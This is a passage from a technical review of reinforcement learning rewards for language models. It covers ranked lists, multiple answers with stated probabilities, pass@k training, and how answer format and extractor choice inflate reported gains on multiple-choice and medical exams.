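| Pointwise | 31.1 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 30.8 | 62.6 |
| Reciprocal rank | 33.8 | 22.7 | 11.0 | 32.4 | 68.9 |
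| NDCG | 33.8 | 21.5 | 13.2 | 32.8 | 67.6 |

Both rank-based rewards raised the average by 1 point, while the pointwise reward lowered it by 1.7. However, the pointwise reward isn't a hit reward, and it uses another model's judgments instead of the relevance labels. It may have lowered the average more because it trained the model to copy those judgments than because it ignored rank.

Cai and colleagues prefer the reciprocal-rank reward and call it more robust, but each rank-based reward did better on two of the four groups. This tie is unsurprising because the two rewards can produce nearly the same advantages in GRPO. If five scorings of a relevant document place it 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th, reciprocal rank gives advantages of +1.87, +0.15, −0.43, −0.71 and −0.88, and NDCG gives +1.86, +0.19, −0.41, −0.72 and −0.92. The choice of reward matters more when the positions are far apart or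 the relevant item can be missing.

### What a list of diagnoses lacks

Rankings are easier to reward in recommendation and document search than in diagnosis, partly because the length of the list is fixed. The movie lists have 20 places, beam search returns 10 or 16 products, and a document ranker receives its candidates from a search engine. A model that writes its own list of diagnoses can keep adding candidates, and DCG discourages this even less than reciprocal rank does, because the credit it gives falls more slowly down the list. Asking for a fixed number and penalizing extras, as Rank-GRPO does, would solve this but force the model to pad the list when only two diagnoses are plausible.

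The candidates are also known in advance. With a catalog, a program can block invalid products, recognize a correct title and give no credit for repeats. Diagnoses, by contrast, have synonyms, so a judge that checks each line separately could accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" and reward the same diagnosis twice. The document ranker has an even easier task because it doesn't have to generate candidates.

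A movie conversation can have many relevant answers. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, 13 movies counted as relevant when a user wanted good 3D effects for a virtual reality headset. After supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model listed three of them, in places 2, 5 and 8, for an NDCG of 24.9. After Rank-GRPO, its list scored 44.4. A medical exam question usually has one answer in its key, so a sensible second diagnosis earns no more than an absurd one. Credit by position then provides much less information, because at most one place in each list can be correct. A rank-based reward can still help when there is only one label, as with Evo-Rec's products and most of ERANK's training queries.

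Rank-GRPO would also need a change for models that reason before answering. Its movie recommenders write only titles, so every word belongs to a position in the list. When a model reasons about a patient before listing diagnoses, the reasoning affects the whole list, so it would presumably need a reward based on all of it. Each diagnosis could still get its own return.

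## Several answers with stated probabilities

A ranked list doesn't show how confident the model is in each diagnosis, and that confidence could affect which test a doctor orders next. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Multi-Answer RL to train Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to write a fixed number of different answers in one response. In one version, the model also states the probability that each answer is correct.

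### Counting correct answers

The model reasons once and then writes K answers, each in its own tags. K was 3 in the main experiments. Without probabilities, the reward is the number of answers that are in the key, which may hold several. If the key holds N answers, this reward has some familiar special cases:

- **N = 1, K = 1:** the ordinary correctness reward.
- **N = 1, K above 1:** 1 if any of the K answers is correct, which is the hit reward for a list of fixed length. Puri and colleagues equate it with pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds.
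- **N above 1, K at most N:** full marks for K different correct answers, even if the key holds more.
- **N above 1, K at least N:** full marks only for finding every answer in the key.

Pass@K usually refers to separate responses, which can repeat each other. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of having tuberculosis, 30% pneumonia, 20% bronchitis and 10% a tumor. If a model draws three answers separately in those proportions, they include the right one 64% of the time. A model that always gives the most likely diagnosis is right 40% of the time, no matter how many times it tries. A single response that lists the three most likely diagnoses includes the right one 90% of the time.

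To prevent repeats, Puri and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if two answers have the same text after normalization. The fixed K also removes the incentive to lengthen the list. Like the hit reward, though, this reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers.

### Why the honest probability scores best

The reward for probabilities comes from an earlier method for single answers, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and used this reward:

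reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, which a meteorologist proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is a penalty, so a lower score is better.

Suppose an answer is right 40% of the time. The average penalty for stating q is:

0.4 × (1 − q)² + 0.6 × q² = (q − 0.4)² + 0.24

The first term on the right is zero only when q is 0.4. The average penalty is 0.28 for stating 0.6, 0.40 for stating 0 and 0.60 for stating 1. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability always gives the best average score.

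A proper scoring rule alone doesn't favor correct answers. With only the Brier penalty, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty, while an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, stated as 40%, would receive an average penalty of 0.24. Adding c to the reward fixes this. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². That gives 0.16 for the 40% answer, 0.04 for a 20% answer and 0 for a deliberately wrong one, so the answer most likely to be correct gets the highest average reward.

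Some proper rules, such as the logarithmic score, don't have this property. The logarithmic penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If an answer has a 40% chance of being correct and the model reports 40%, it earns 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0%. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any proper rule whose penalty is bounded, if the correctness reward has enough weight.

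RLCR was tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. One or both paragraphs were removed from two-thirds of the questions, so that a model would often have good reason to be unsure. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. With ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. With RLCR, its accuracy was 62.1% and its calibration error was 0.03. On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.21 with RLCR.

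A model trained with RLCR gives only one answer per response, so nothing forces its confidences to be consistent across responses. On unfamiliar datasets, its confidences in different answers to the same question often added up to more than 1, although only one answer could be correct. When a single response lists all the candidates, a program can check the total. Puri and colleagues did this for questions with a single correct answer, and withheld the format reward from responses whose total exceeded 1. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) independently extended RLCR to sets of answers, with a focus on calibration.

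### The reward for one patient

For several answers, Puri and colleagues average the Brier score over the set and subtract it from the number of correct answers. In one of their examples, a 61-year-old man with chronic lung disease is coughing up blood and has chest pain and a fever. The key accepts nine conditions. The trained model answered:

| Diagnosis | Stated probability | In the key? | Squared error |
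|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.45 | No | 0.45² = 0.2025 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | Yes | 0.65² = 0.4225 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.20 | Yes | 0.80² = 0.6400 |

The average squared error is 0.42, so the reward is 2 − 0.42 = 1.58. If the model had stated 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6 instead, the reward would have been 1.93. Replacing the embolism with bronchitis, which is in the key, and keeping the original probabilities would have raised it to 2.55. The reward counts each correct answer in full but subtracts only the average squared error (the Brier score), so finding another correct diagnosis usually raises the reward more than improving the probabilities does, and the difference grows with K.

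The probabilities in this answer add up to 1, as if only one diagnosis could be correct. The answer key accepts several, so each probability should be the chance that the diagnosis is in the key.

Stated probabilities also make a fixed list length less awkward, because the model can assign a probability of 0 to any diagnosis it includes only to fill the list, without losing reward.

Puri and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because earlier work found that omitting it made training more stable when stated probabilities were very inaccurate. With the division, tiny differences in the Brier score between otherwise equal responses could count as much as finding another correct diagnosis.

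### Diagnosis, missing information and code

The experiments covered three tasks. The first, DDXPlus, gives a patient's symptoms and history. Its answer key is a list of plausible conditions, and a diagnosis must exactly match a name on that list. The second was HotpotQA again, but with one or both of the needed paragraphs always missing. The third was MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with tests.

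The table gives the results without stated probabilities. "Correct" is the number of correct answers in a set of three, and "first" is the accuracy of the first answer. For three separate responses, "first" is the accuracy of a response picked at random.

| | Diagnosis, correct | Diagnosis, first | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, first | Code, correct | Code, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted for three | 0.31 | 24% | 0.20 | 17% | 0.91 | 34% |
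| Trained on single answers, three responses | 0.62 | 50% | 0.17 | 19% | 0.98 | 29% |
| Trained on single answers, prompted for three | 0.67 | 42% | 0.23 | 17% | 0.95 | 35% |
| Multi-Answer RL | 0.79 | 42% | 0.27 | 19% | 1.35 | 49% |

The paper's formula for the first measure divides by K, which would make 0.79 the share of answers that are correct. That is very unlikely if only 42% of first answers are correct, because the second and third would have to be correct nearly every time. The figures are probably counts, with repeated answers counted once.

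On that reading, Multi-Answer RL improved diagnosis only in the second and third places. When asked for three diagnoses, the single-answer model gave an average of 0.67 correct ones, 0.42 of them in first place. Multi-Answer RL added 0.12, but its first answer was no better. Anyone who reads only the first diagnosis would do better with the single-answer model, which was right 50% of the time when it gave one answer. With stated probabilities, the single-answer model's lead was larger, at 55% against 43%.

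The single-answer model also fell to 42% when asked for three answers, so the format seems to cause the loss. Training could have recovered it, but the set reward doesn't encourage that, and Puri and colleagues didn't try a rank-based reward.

The HotpotQA results are inconsistent. Three responses reportedly include the correct answer 17% of the time, but one picked at random from the three is correct 19% of the time, which is impossible. The improvement from 17% to 27% is therefore probably smaller than it looks. Compared with prompting the single-answer model for three answers, the improvement is 4 percentage points.

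In coding, Multi-Answer RL improved both measures, and the first program passed its tests 49% of the time, compared with 29% after single-answer training. Single-answer training seems to have helped little here, since the untrained model scored 34% when asked for three programs, but Multi-Answer RL still beat the untrained model by 15 points. Puri and colleagues don't explain why writing three programs should make the first one better.

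The paper counts two programs as different if their syntax trees, which represent the code's structure, are different. By this measure, nearly all the programs from Multi-Answer RL were distinct (2.98 in each set of three, against 2.09 for separate responses). But the measure can count programs that use the same method as distinct. One exercise is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits, and two of the model's three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, with slightly different variables. The third repeatedly divides by ten and counts zero as having no digits, so it would wrongly report that 0 and 5 differ in length, although the paper presents all three programs as correct.

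Drawing more answers from each model gives clearer evidence of variety. Puri and colleagues drew 30 diagnoses per patient from each model, as 30 separate responses from the single-answer model and 10 sets of three from the model trained with Multi-Answer RL. The Multi-Answer model produced about 8 different diagnoses per patient, compared with about 4 for the single-answer model, and more of its diagnoses were correct.

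The paper also reports that when models were trained to give two, three, four and five diagnoses, the number of correct ones rose each time. An appendix gives 0.78, 0.68, 0.65 and 0.62. If these are the shares of diagnoses that were correct, the number does rise, from 1.6 to 3.1, but a set of three would then contain two correct diagnoses instead of 0.79. The paper doesn't resolve this discrepancy, so the size of the rise is less certain than the rise itself.

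### Where the token savings come from

Three separate responses repeat much of the same reasoning. The table shows the average number of tokens needed for three answers.

| | Diagnosis | HotpotQA | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single answers, three responses | 1,191 | 1,466 | 512 |
| Trained on single answers, prompted for three | 695 | 551 | 695 |
| Multi-Answer RL | 677 | 544 | 235 |

For diagnosis and HotpotQA, almost all the token savings come from asking for three answers in one response, which needs no special training. The training itself made responses much shorter only in coding. Using fewer tokens doesn't guarantee a faster answer, because a computer can generate three separate responses in parallel but has to generate a single response one token at a time.

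### How good the probabilities were

To compare calibration, Puri and colleagues asked every model for probabilities, including those not trained to give them. The table gives the expected calibration error of the first answer.

| Training | Diagnosis | HotpotQA | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer with probability (RLCR) | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
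| Three answers, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers with probabilities | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Adding the Brier score reduced the error in every case, with almost no loss of correct answers. The three-answer model with probabilities found 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.79 without them, and did equally well or slightly better on the other two tasks.

With an error of 0.01 for diagnosis, the model's probabilities were right on average, but they barely distinguished the patients it had diagnosed correctly from the others. The first diagnosis was correct 43% of the time, and the other two must have been correct about 17% of the time each. A model that gave 43%, 17% and 17% for every patient would have an average Brier score of 0.245 on the first answer and 0.176 on all three. The trained model scored almost the same, with 0.24 and 0.18. A doctor could learn from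 its probabilities roughly how far to trust the model in general, but little about whether its diagnosis of a particular patient was right.

On HotpotQA, calibration was worse when the model gave three answers than with RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that its three probabilities tended to add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its sets contained the correct answer. Lower totals would have earned more reward, but GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, and the model apparently sampled low totals too rarely to learn them. This tendency would do little harm in diagnosis, where a set contained 0.77 correct answers on average, so a total near 1 was about right.

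### When separate responses are correct in different ways

Multi-Answer RL changes what a response contains, while another approach keeps one answer per response and changes how the responses to a question share the reward. This second approach addresses a weakness of GRPO on questions with several correct answers. Suppose pneumonia and tuberculosis are both correct, and of eight responses, four answer pneumonia, one answers tuberculosis and three are wrong. Each correct response gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. Pneumonia receives four times as much reinforcement as tuberculosis because the model already gave that answer four times as often. Over many steps, pneumonia can replace tuberculosis in the model's responses. Once all eight responses are correct, the advantages are zero, so the reward does not restore the lost variety.

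One remedy is to reward pass@k directly. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, divide the responses into sets of k and give each set a reward of 1 if any member is correct. They compute an advantage for each set and pass it on to the members. Their final version uses a formula that covers every possible set:

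average set reward = 1 − (number of sets with only wrong responses) / (number of all sets)

Eight responses form 56 possible sets of three. If two of the responses are correct, 20 of those sets contain only wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.64. A correct response then gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 in ordinary GRPO. If six or more responses are correct, every set contains a correct one and the question provides no training signal, so the model stops narrowing its answers on questions it can mostly solve.

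However, this reward gives a second correct answer no more credit than a repeat of the first. In the example with pneumonia and tuberculosis, all five correct responses would get +0.13. *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes a more general method, in which the score can be any function of a set of responses that doesn't depend on their order, such as the number of different correct diagnoses. With that score, if a response's advantage is the average score of the sets of three that contain it, minus the average over all sets of three, then tuberculosis gets +0.55, pneumonia −0.02 and a wrong answer −0.16. Training would then favor tuberculosis, the correct answer that the model rarely gives.

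Researchers report different effects on the accuracy of a single response, or pass@1. Chen and colleagues found that training on pass@k raised pass@k without lowering pass@1. In code-generation experiments by Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, pass@1 sometimes fell. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain how that can happen. On any one question, the two rewards push the model in the same direction, but pass@k multiplies the push by:

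k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

Here p is the chance that a single response is correct. With k = 3, the weight is 2.43 for a question the model gets right 10% of the time and 0.03 for one it gets right 90% of the time. All questions share the same model, so learning a hard question can make the model worse at an easier one. Pass@k gives the hard question 81 times the weight, so if enough questions conflict in this way, pass@k rises while pass@1 falls.

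This probably isn't the main reason Multi-Answer RL gave worse first diagnoses, because the model trained on single answers lost the same 8 points when Puri and colleagues merely asked it for three diagnoses.

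## From mathematics to multiple choice: how much of the gain is answer format

Answer format affects test scores as well as rewards. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained open models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to medicine. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6%, and Mistral-Small-24B from 31.7% to 78.8%. The paper presents such gains as evidence that the training generalizes. But mathematics problems contain hardly any law or medicine, so the models must have had most of this knowledge already. Training may have made them better at using it, or it may only have taught them to write their answers where an extractor would find them.

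### One answer, scored twice

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured the second effect by re-scoring the outputs of released models, without training anything. One question from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, asks for a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." SimpleRL-Zoo's trained version of it ends with B in an answer box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only the box marks the base model wrong.

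Lyu scored every output with extractors copied from public code, and called the rise in accuracy from base model to trained model the reported gain. Lyu then scored the same outputs with a fixed extractor, which accepts a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or alone on a line. The rise it finds is the fixed-extractor gain, and the rest of the reported gain is format gain:

format share = (reported gain − fixed-extractor gain) / reported gain

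On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the reported gain was 30.6 points with the box-only extractors, but the gain was only 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. Answer format therefore accounts for (30.6 − 9.8) / 30.6 = 68% of the reported gain.

Even 9.8 points is probably too high an estimate of the gain. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses, but in only 7 of the trained model's. Many of the 56 did give an answer, usually by copying out the whole option on its own line, which the fixed extractor doesn't recognize. With an extractor that could read most of these, the gain was 1.0 point. If that is right, the format share for this example is 97%.

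### The pooled result

Lyu compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, using two prompts and four public extractors. The reported gain averaged 22.5 points across the 46 comparisons where it was clearly positive. With the fixed extractor, the average gain on the same outputs was 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain.

The trained models used the box more often. Among responses with an answer that the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. The difference was larger on questions where neither model reached the token limit (34.7% for base models and 81.9% for trained models), so responses cut off before their final answer don't explain it. On free-form mathematics, base and trained models both boxed at least 96% of the answers that the fixed extractor could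 read, and there was almost no format gain with the box-only extractors.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules might have produced the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown the correct answer or which model had written each response, and a third settled their disagreements. This gave a format share of 77%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 85%. The share was between 75% and 87% under other choices, such as leaving out one pair of models or using only one prompt. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, because the base models often did not box their answers.

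### The gain depends on the extractor

For each extractor, the table shows the gain measured in the ARC-Challenge example and the format share across all comparisons in the pooled result that used that extractor.

| Extractor | What it reads | Gain in the example | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | The last box | +30.6 | 85% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | The box, then letters in the text | +1.0 | 56% |
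| simple-evals | A line such as "Answer: B" | −1.8 | Only two comparisons |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | The box or a stated answer | +9.8 | |

The simple-evals extractor looks for a line that Lyu never asked for in the prompts. The trained models put their answers in boxes instead, and the extractor scored them at exactly 0% in most of the readable comparisons. Across all models, tests and prompts, the highest and lowest gains calculated from the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points.

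The two box-only extractors account for 89% of the reported gain behind the 82% figure. Leaving out both lowers the share from 82% to 63% and leaves only 11 comparisons. The range of 75% to 87% doesn't cover this case, because Lyu left out one extractor at a time. The 82% therefore mostly describes the effect of using a box-only extractor on these tests, which Lyu chose to do but the projects that wrote those extractors did not.

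Published results could still contain format gains. Lyu surveyed 18 releases of reasoning models and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results from outside the training domain. At least 13 of those sets were scored by extracting answers from generated text. Lyu recommends naming the extractor, reporting how many of the base model's answers it can parse, and re-scoring the saved outputs with a second extractor, none of which requires more training.

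### A larger model and other limits

The result did not hold for Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO-trained version. Over nine comparisons, the average reported gain was 10.4 points and the average fixed-extractor gain was 10.2, for a format share of 2%. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. When asked to box its answer, the 32-billion-parameter base model did so in 99% of responses, compared with 42% for the smaller base models. One larger pair is not enough to tell whether the size, the training method or the base model made the difference.

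The 2% is partly a coincidence. When the prompt didn't ask for a boxed answer, the MATH extractor could parse at most 3% of the base model's answers and 12% to 19% of the trained model's. The reported gain came from those few boxed answers and happened to be about as large as the real one. With the fixed extractor, which could parse most responses from both models, the gains were 10.4 to 12.8 points, so this pair is good evidence of real transfer from mathematics to other subjects.

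The four smaller pairs come from one research group's releases, and the three based on Qwen models account for 98.5% of the pooled reported gain. The format share also varies with the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, it was 31% in a pilot with a different prompt, compared with 88% and 86% with the two main prompts.

A fixed extractor can also fail. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, training moved the answers to places that Lyu's extractor didn't read, so measured accuracy fell by 19 points. Among the responses the extractor could read, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model (75.5% against 73.8%). Lyu excluded this pair of models because the extractor could read far fewer of the trained model's answers than the base model's.

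Lyu didn't reproduce SimpleRL-Zoo's own evaluation, so the 82% can't be applied to its published gains. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, the available figures are:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Published by SimpleRL-Zoo | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Lyu's outputs, box-only extractor | 24.0% | 55.8% |
| Lyu's outputs, fixed extractor | 53.6% | 57.4% |

The trained model scores about the same in every row, while the base model's score varies by 30 points. The published evaluation therefore probably missed many of the base model's correct answers, but these scores don't establish how. SimpleRL-Zoo adapted its scoring script from that of Qwen2.5-Math, whose extractor shows a loss of 12.2 points on Lyu's outputs.

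### What remains as transfer

The remaining gain of 4.0 points for the four smaller pairs probably overestimates typical transfer, because Lyu selected comparisons with large reported gains. Across all 25 combinations of models, test and prompt that the fixed extractor could read, Lyu's totals give an average gain of 1.6 points.

Some of the remaining gain may also come from the trained model stating an answer more often. In the pilot with the different prompt, the fixed-extractor gain was 12.4 points, but the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses, compared with 24% for the trained model. Among responses with a readable answer, accuracy was 55.8% for the base model and 56.7% for the trained model. Finishing with a clear answer is useful to users, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning about law or medicine.

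Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove such differences by training every model on the test itself before scoring it. They gave each model one question with its answer, then used reinforcement learning on the other questions, treating the model's own most common answer as correct. Before this step, trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points on mathematics. Afterwards the gap nearly disappeared, although models trained on a stronger model's responses kept an advantage. This step is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics and may also improve the base model's reasoning, so the experiment shows that a base model can catch up quickly, but not that the original gap was all format.

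### Format first, reasoning later

Two studies separated format from correctness during their own training runs. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured both strict accuracy, which required the correct answer in the right layout, and lenient accuracy, which ignored the layout. A short run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. They got a similar result without training by strengthening a few of the base model's internal features, which were linked to things like arithmetic symbols and paragraph breaks. But when they continued training for 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved the answers themselves.

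Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, found an even larger gap between strict and lenient gains on grade-school mathematics. Their prompt asked for the answer after four hash marks. Training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's strict accuracy from 11.1% to 75.4%, a gain of 64 points, but raised its lenient accuracy by less than 5. When people judged a sample of the responses, the estimated gain was 2 to 5 points, with margins of error that included zero. In a separate comparison, the strict gain fell from 63 points to 7 when the reward did not require the hash marks.

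When a model starts with a low score, much of its gain could therefore come from learning the answer format. This may also apply to the medical study, whose starting model scored only 13.43% on multiple-choice questions.

### Rewarding only the format

If much of the early gain comes from format, a reward that ignores correctness should produce some of it. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics. Its format-only reward was 1 if the response was laid out like a proper solution and a program could parse the answer as mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three mathematics tests.

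| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, with extra pretraining | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 |
| Mathstral, 7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 |

The format-only reward achieved 77% to 91% of the correctness reward's gain with the Qwen models, but only 59% with Llama and 44% with Mathstral. One of the tests has 30 problems, so one problem on it changes the average scores by 1.1 points. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 85% of the improvement came in the first 15 steps. The two rewards did equally well during those steps, but the format-only model stopped improving afterwards.

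Hardly any of this carried over to multiple choice. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.2% before training, 25.8% after training with the correctness reward and 25.3% after format-only training. All three scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded the same model for putting anything in a box. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 for a correctness reward. Random rewards, which don't favor any format, raised it by 21.4 points, so learning to use the box can't be the whole explanation. The model often reasoned by writing Python code, which it could not run. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training made this habit more common, whichever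 reward was used. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from these rewards or got worse.

Later papers give conflicting explanations. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limit on how far probabilities can move in one update, which can favor behaviors the model already has. This can't fully explain the format results, since Xin and colleagues removed the limit and still got large gains with a reward for format and length. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. They consider the cause unsettled.

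The base model's score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the prompt template lowered the Qwen model's score, and that training mostly restored the score the untrained model achieved without the template. In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most reported lower scores for their base models than official or standardized evaluations did, and some trained models scored below a properly tested base model. They point to sampling settings and limits on response length as possible causes, along with answer format and parsing.

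Format-only training is therefore a useful baseline for other methods. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded models for being confident and generally got better results than with a format-only reward, which suggests its gains did not come only from formatting. A format reward can't help a model that doesn't know how to solve the problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training failures, describes runs in which the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero.

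### A learned format can override the prompt

Learning a format also differs from learning to follow formatting instructions. Chang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to put its answers in a box, then asked it to write them after four hash marks instead. Before training, the model had followed this instruction 95% of the time. In four of five training runs, the rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and nearly all the responses without the requested format used a box. In the fifth run, the rate rose by 2.5 points.

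A response can also follow the requested format but give the wrong answer in it. Chang and colleagues gave competition problems to a model trained to put its final answer after hash marks. In 67 of 500 responses, the model wrote the correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash marks. An extractor that reads only the requested format would mark all 67 wrong, while one that reads only the box would mark them correct.

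## Training on one format and testing on the others

Re-scoring released models can separate format gains from other gains, but it can't show how the same model would have performed if trained on another format. Taveekitworachai and colleagues made that comparison by testing every model from their medical experiments on all three formats.

### One model, eight kinds of training

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five copies were trained by reinforcement learning, one on multiple choice, one on short answers and three on ranked lists. One ranked-list copy used the hit reward, another used the reciprocal-rank reward, and the third used a reciprocal-rank reward in which a judge decided whether an item was correct. Another three copies, one per format, were trained by supervised fine-tuning on responses from a larger Qwen model.

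The test questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA and the health part of MMLU-Pro. For the short-answer and list tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the questions to work without answer options and dropped those it couldn't convert. It also judged the answers. The table gives the average over the four exams in percent. A list counts as correct if the right answer is anywhere in it.

| Training | Multiple choice | Short answers | Lists |
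|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain prompt | 13.43 | 43.19 | 39.96 |
| None, reasoning prompt | 31.24 | 43.35 | 48.53 |
| Reinforcement, multiple choice | 39.34 | 46.33 | 40.06 |
| Reinforcement, short answers | 36.80 | 25.22 | 3.59 |
| Reinforcement, lists, hit | 22.40 | 19.01 | 56.61 |
| Reinforcement, lists, reciprocal rank | 18.23 | 21.90 | 61.60 |
| Reinforcement, lists, reciprocal rank with judge | 20.49 | 30.36 | 60.90 |
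| Supervised, multiple choice | 39.60 | 48.04 | 57.65 |
| Supervised, short answers | 37.67 | 46.57 | 51.18 |
| Supervised, lists | 10.68 | 1.15 | 48.91 |

Compared with the first row, reinforcement learning on multiple choice raised scores by 26 points on multiple choice and 3 on short answers, but did not raise them on lists. Training on lists raised list scores by 17 to 22 points but lowered short-answer scores by 13 to 24. Training on short answers lowered scores even on short answers, because the model learned to put several diagnoses in one answer box.

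The lowest scores are a poor measure of medical knowledge. When the short-answer model wrote a readable list, it had 3.01 items on average, but the average over all responses was 0.29, so about 90% of responses contained no readable list. To produce the overall score of 3.59%, the remaining 10% must have been right about 37% of the time, close to the untrained model's 40%. The supervised list model, by contrast, kept writing lists when the prompt required another format, so the extractor found no answer.

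### Comparing like with like

The first row is a poor baseline for multiple choice. On MedQA, the untrained model scored 17.99% with the plain prompt, below the 20% expected from random guessing even with five options. It also answered 45.90% of the same exam's questions correctly as short answers, which should be harder without options to choose from. The extractor probably failed to find an answer letter in many of its multiple-choice responses.

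Without any training, prompting the model to reason first raised its multiple-choice average from 13.43% to 31.24%. The table's reinforcement learning results come from tests with reasoning prompts, and its supervised results come from tests with plain prompts. Compared with the untrained model given a reasoning prompt (second row), multiple-choice training adds 8 points rather than 26, and list training lowers the multiple-choice score by 9 to 13 points rather than raising it.

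Multiple-choice training showed no gain on lists against either possible baseline, though it is less clear which baseline is right. The reasoning prompt raised the untrained model's score to 48.53%, but its lists averaged 186 items, many of them repeats. The trained model scored 8 points lower than that. But its list responses averaged only 33 tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning, while three similar runs averaged 129 to 178 tokens on the same test. The 33-token responses look like answers to the plain prompt. If they are, the untrained model's plain-prompt score is the right baseline, and training did not change the list score.

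### An exam that every model failed

MedMCQA has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.78% on it, compared with 94.34% on MedQA. The untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher, at 24.11%, and the highest score of any model, trained or not, was 25.09%. The exam is easier than these scores suggest, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.82% of the rewritten questions correctly without seeing any options.

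The most likely explanation for the low MedMCQA scores is a faulty answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro, two smaller Gemini models and GPT-4.1 mini scored between 82% and 94% on MedQA, but all four scored between 18.05% and 18.91% on MedMCQA. Strong models would get such similar low scores if they mostly agreed on the correct answers and the key was wrong. For example, the file of test questions might contain a placeholder instead of answers, and the scoring program might treat it as the last option. A perfect model's score would then be the share of questions whose correct answer is the last option. This explanation is an inference from the scores, but whatever the cause, the MedMCQA scores don't measure medical knowledge.

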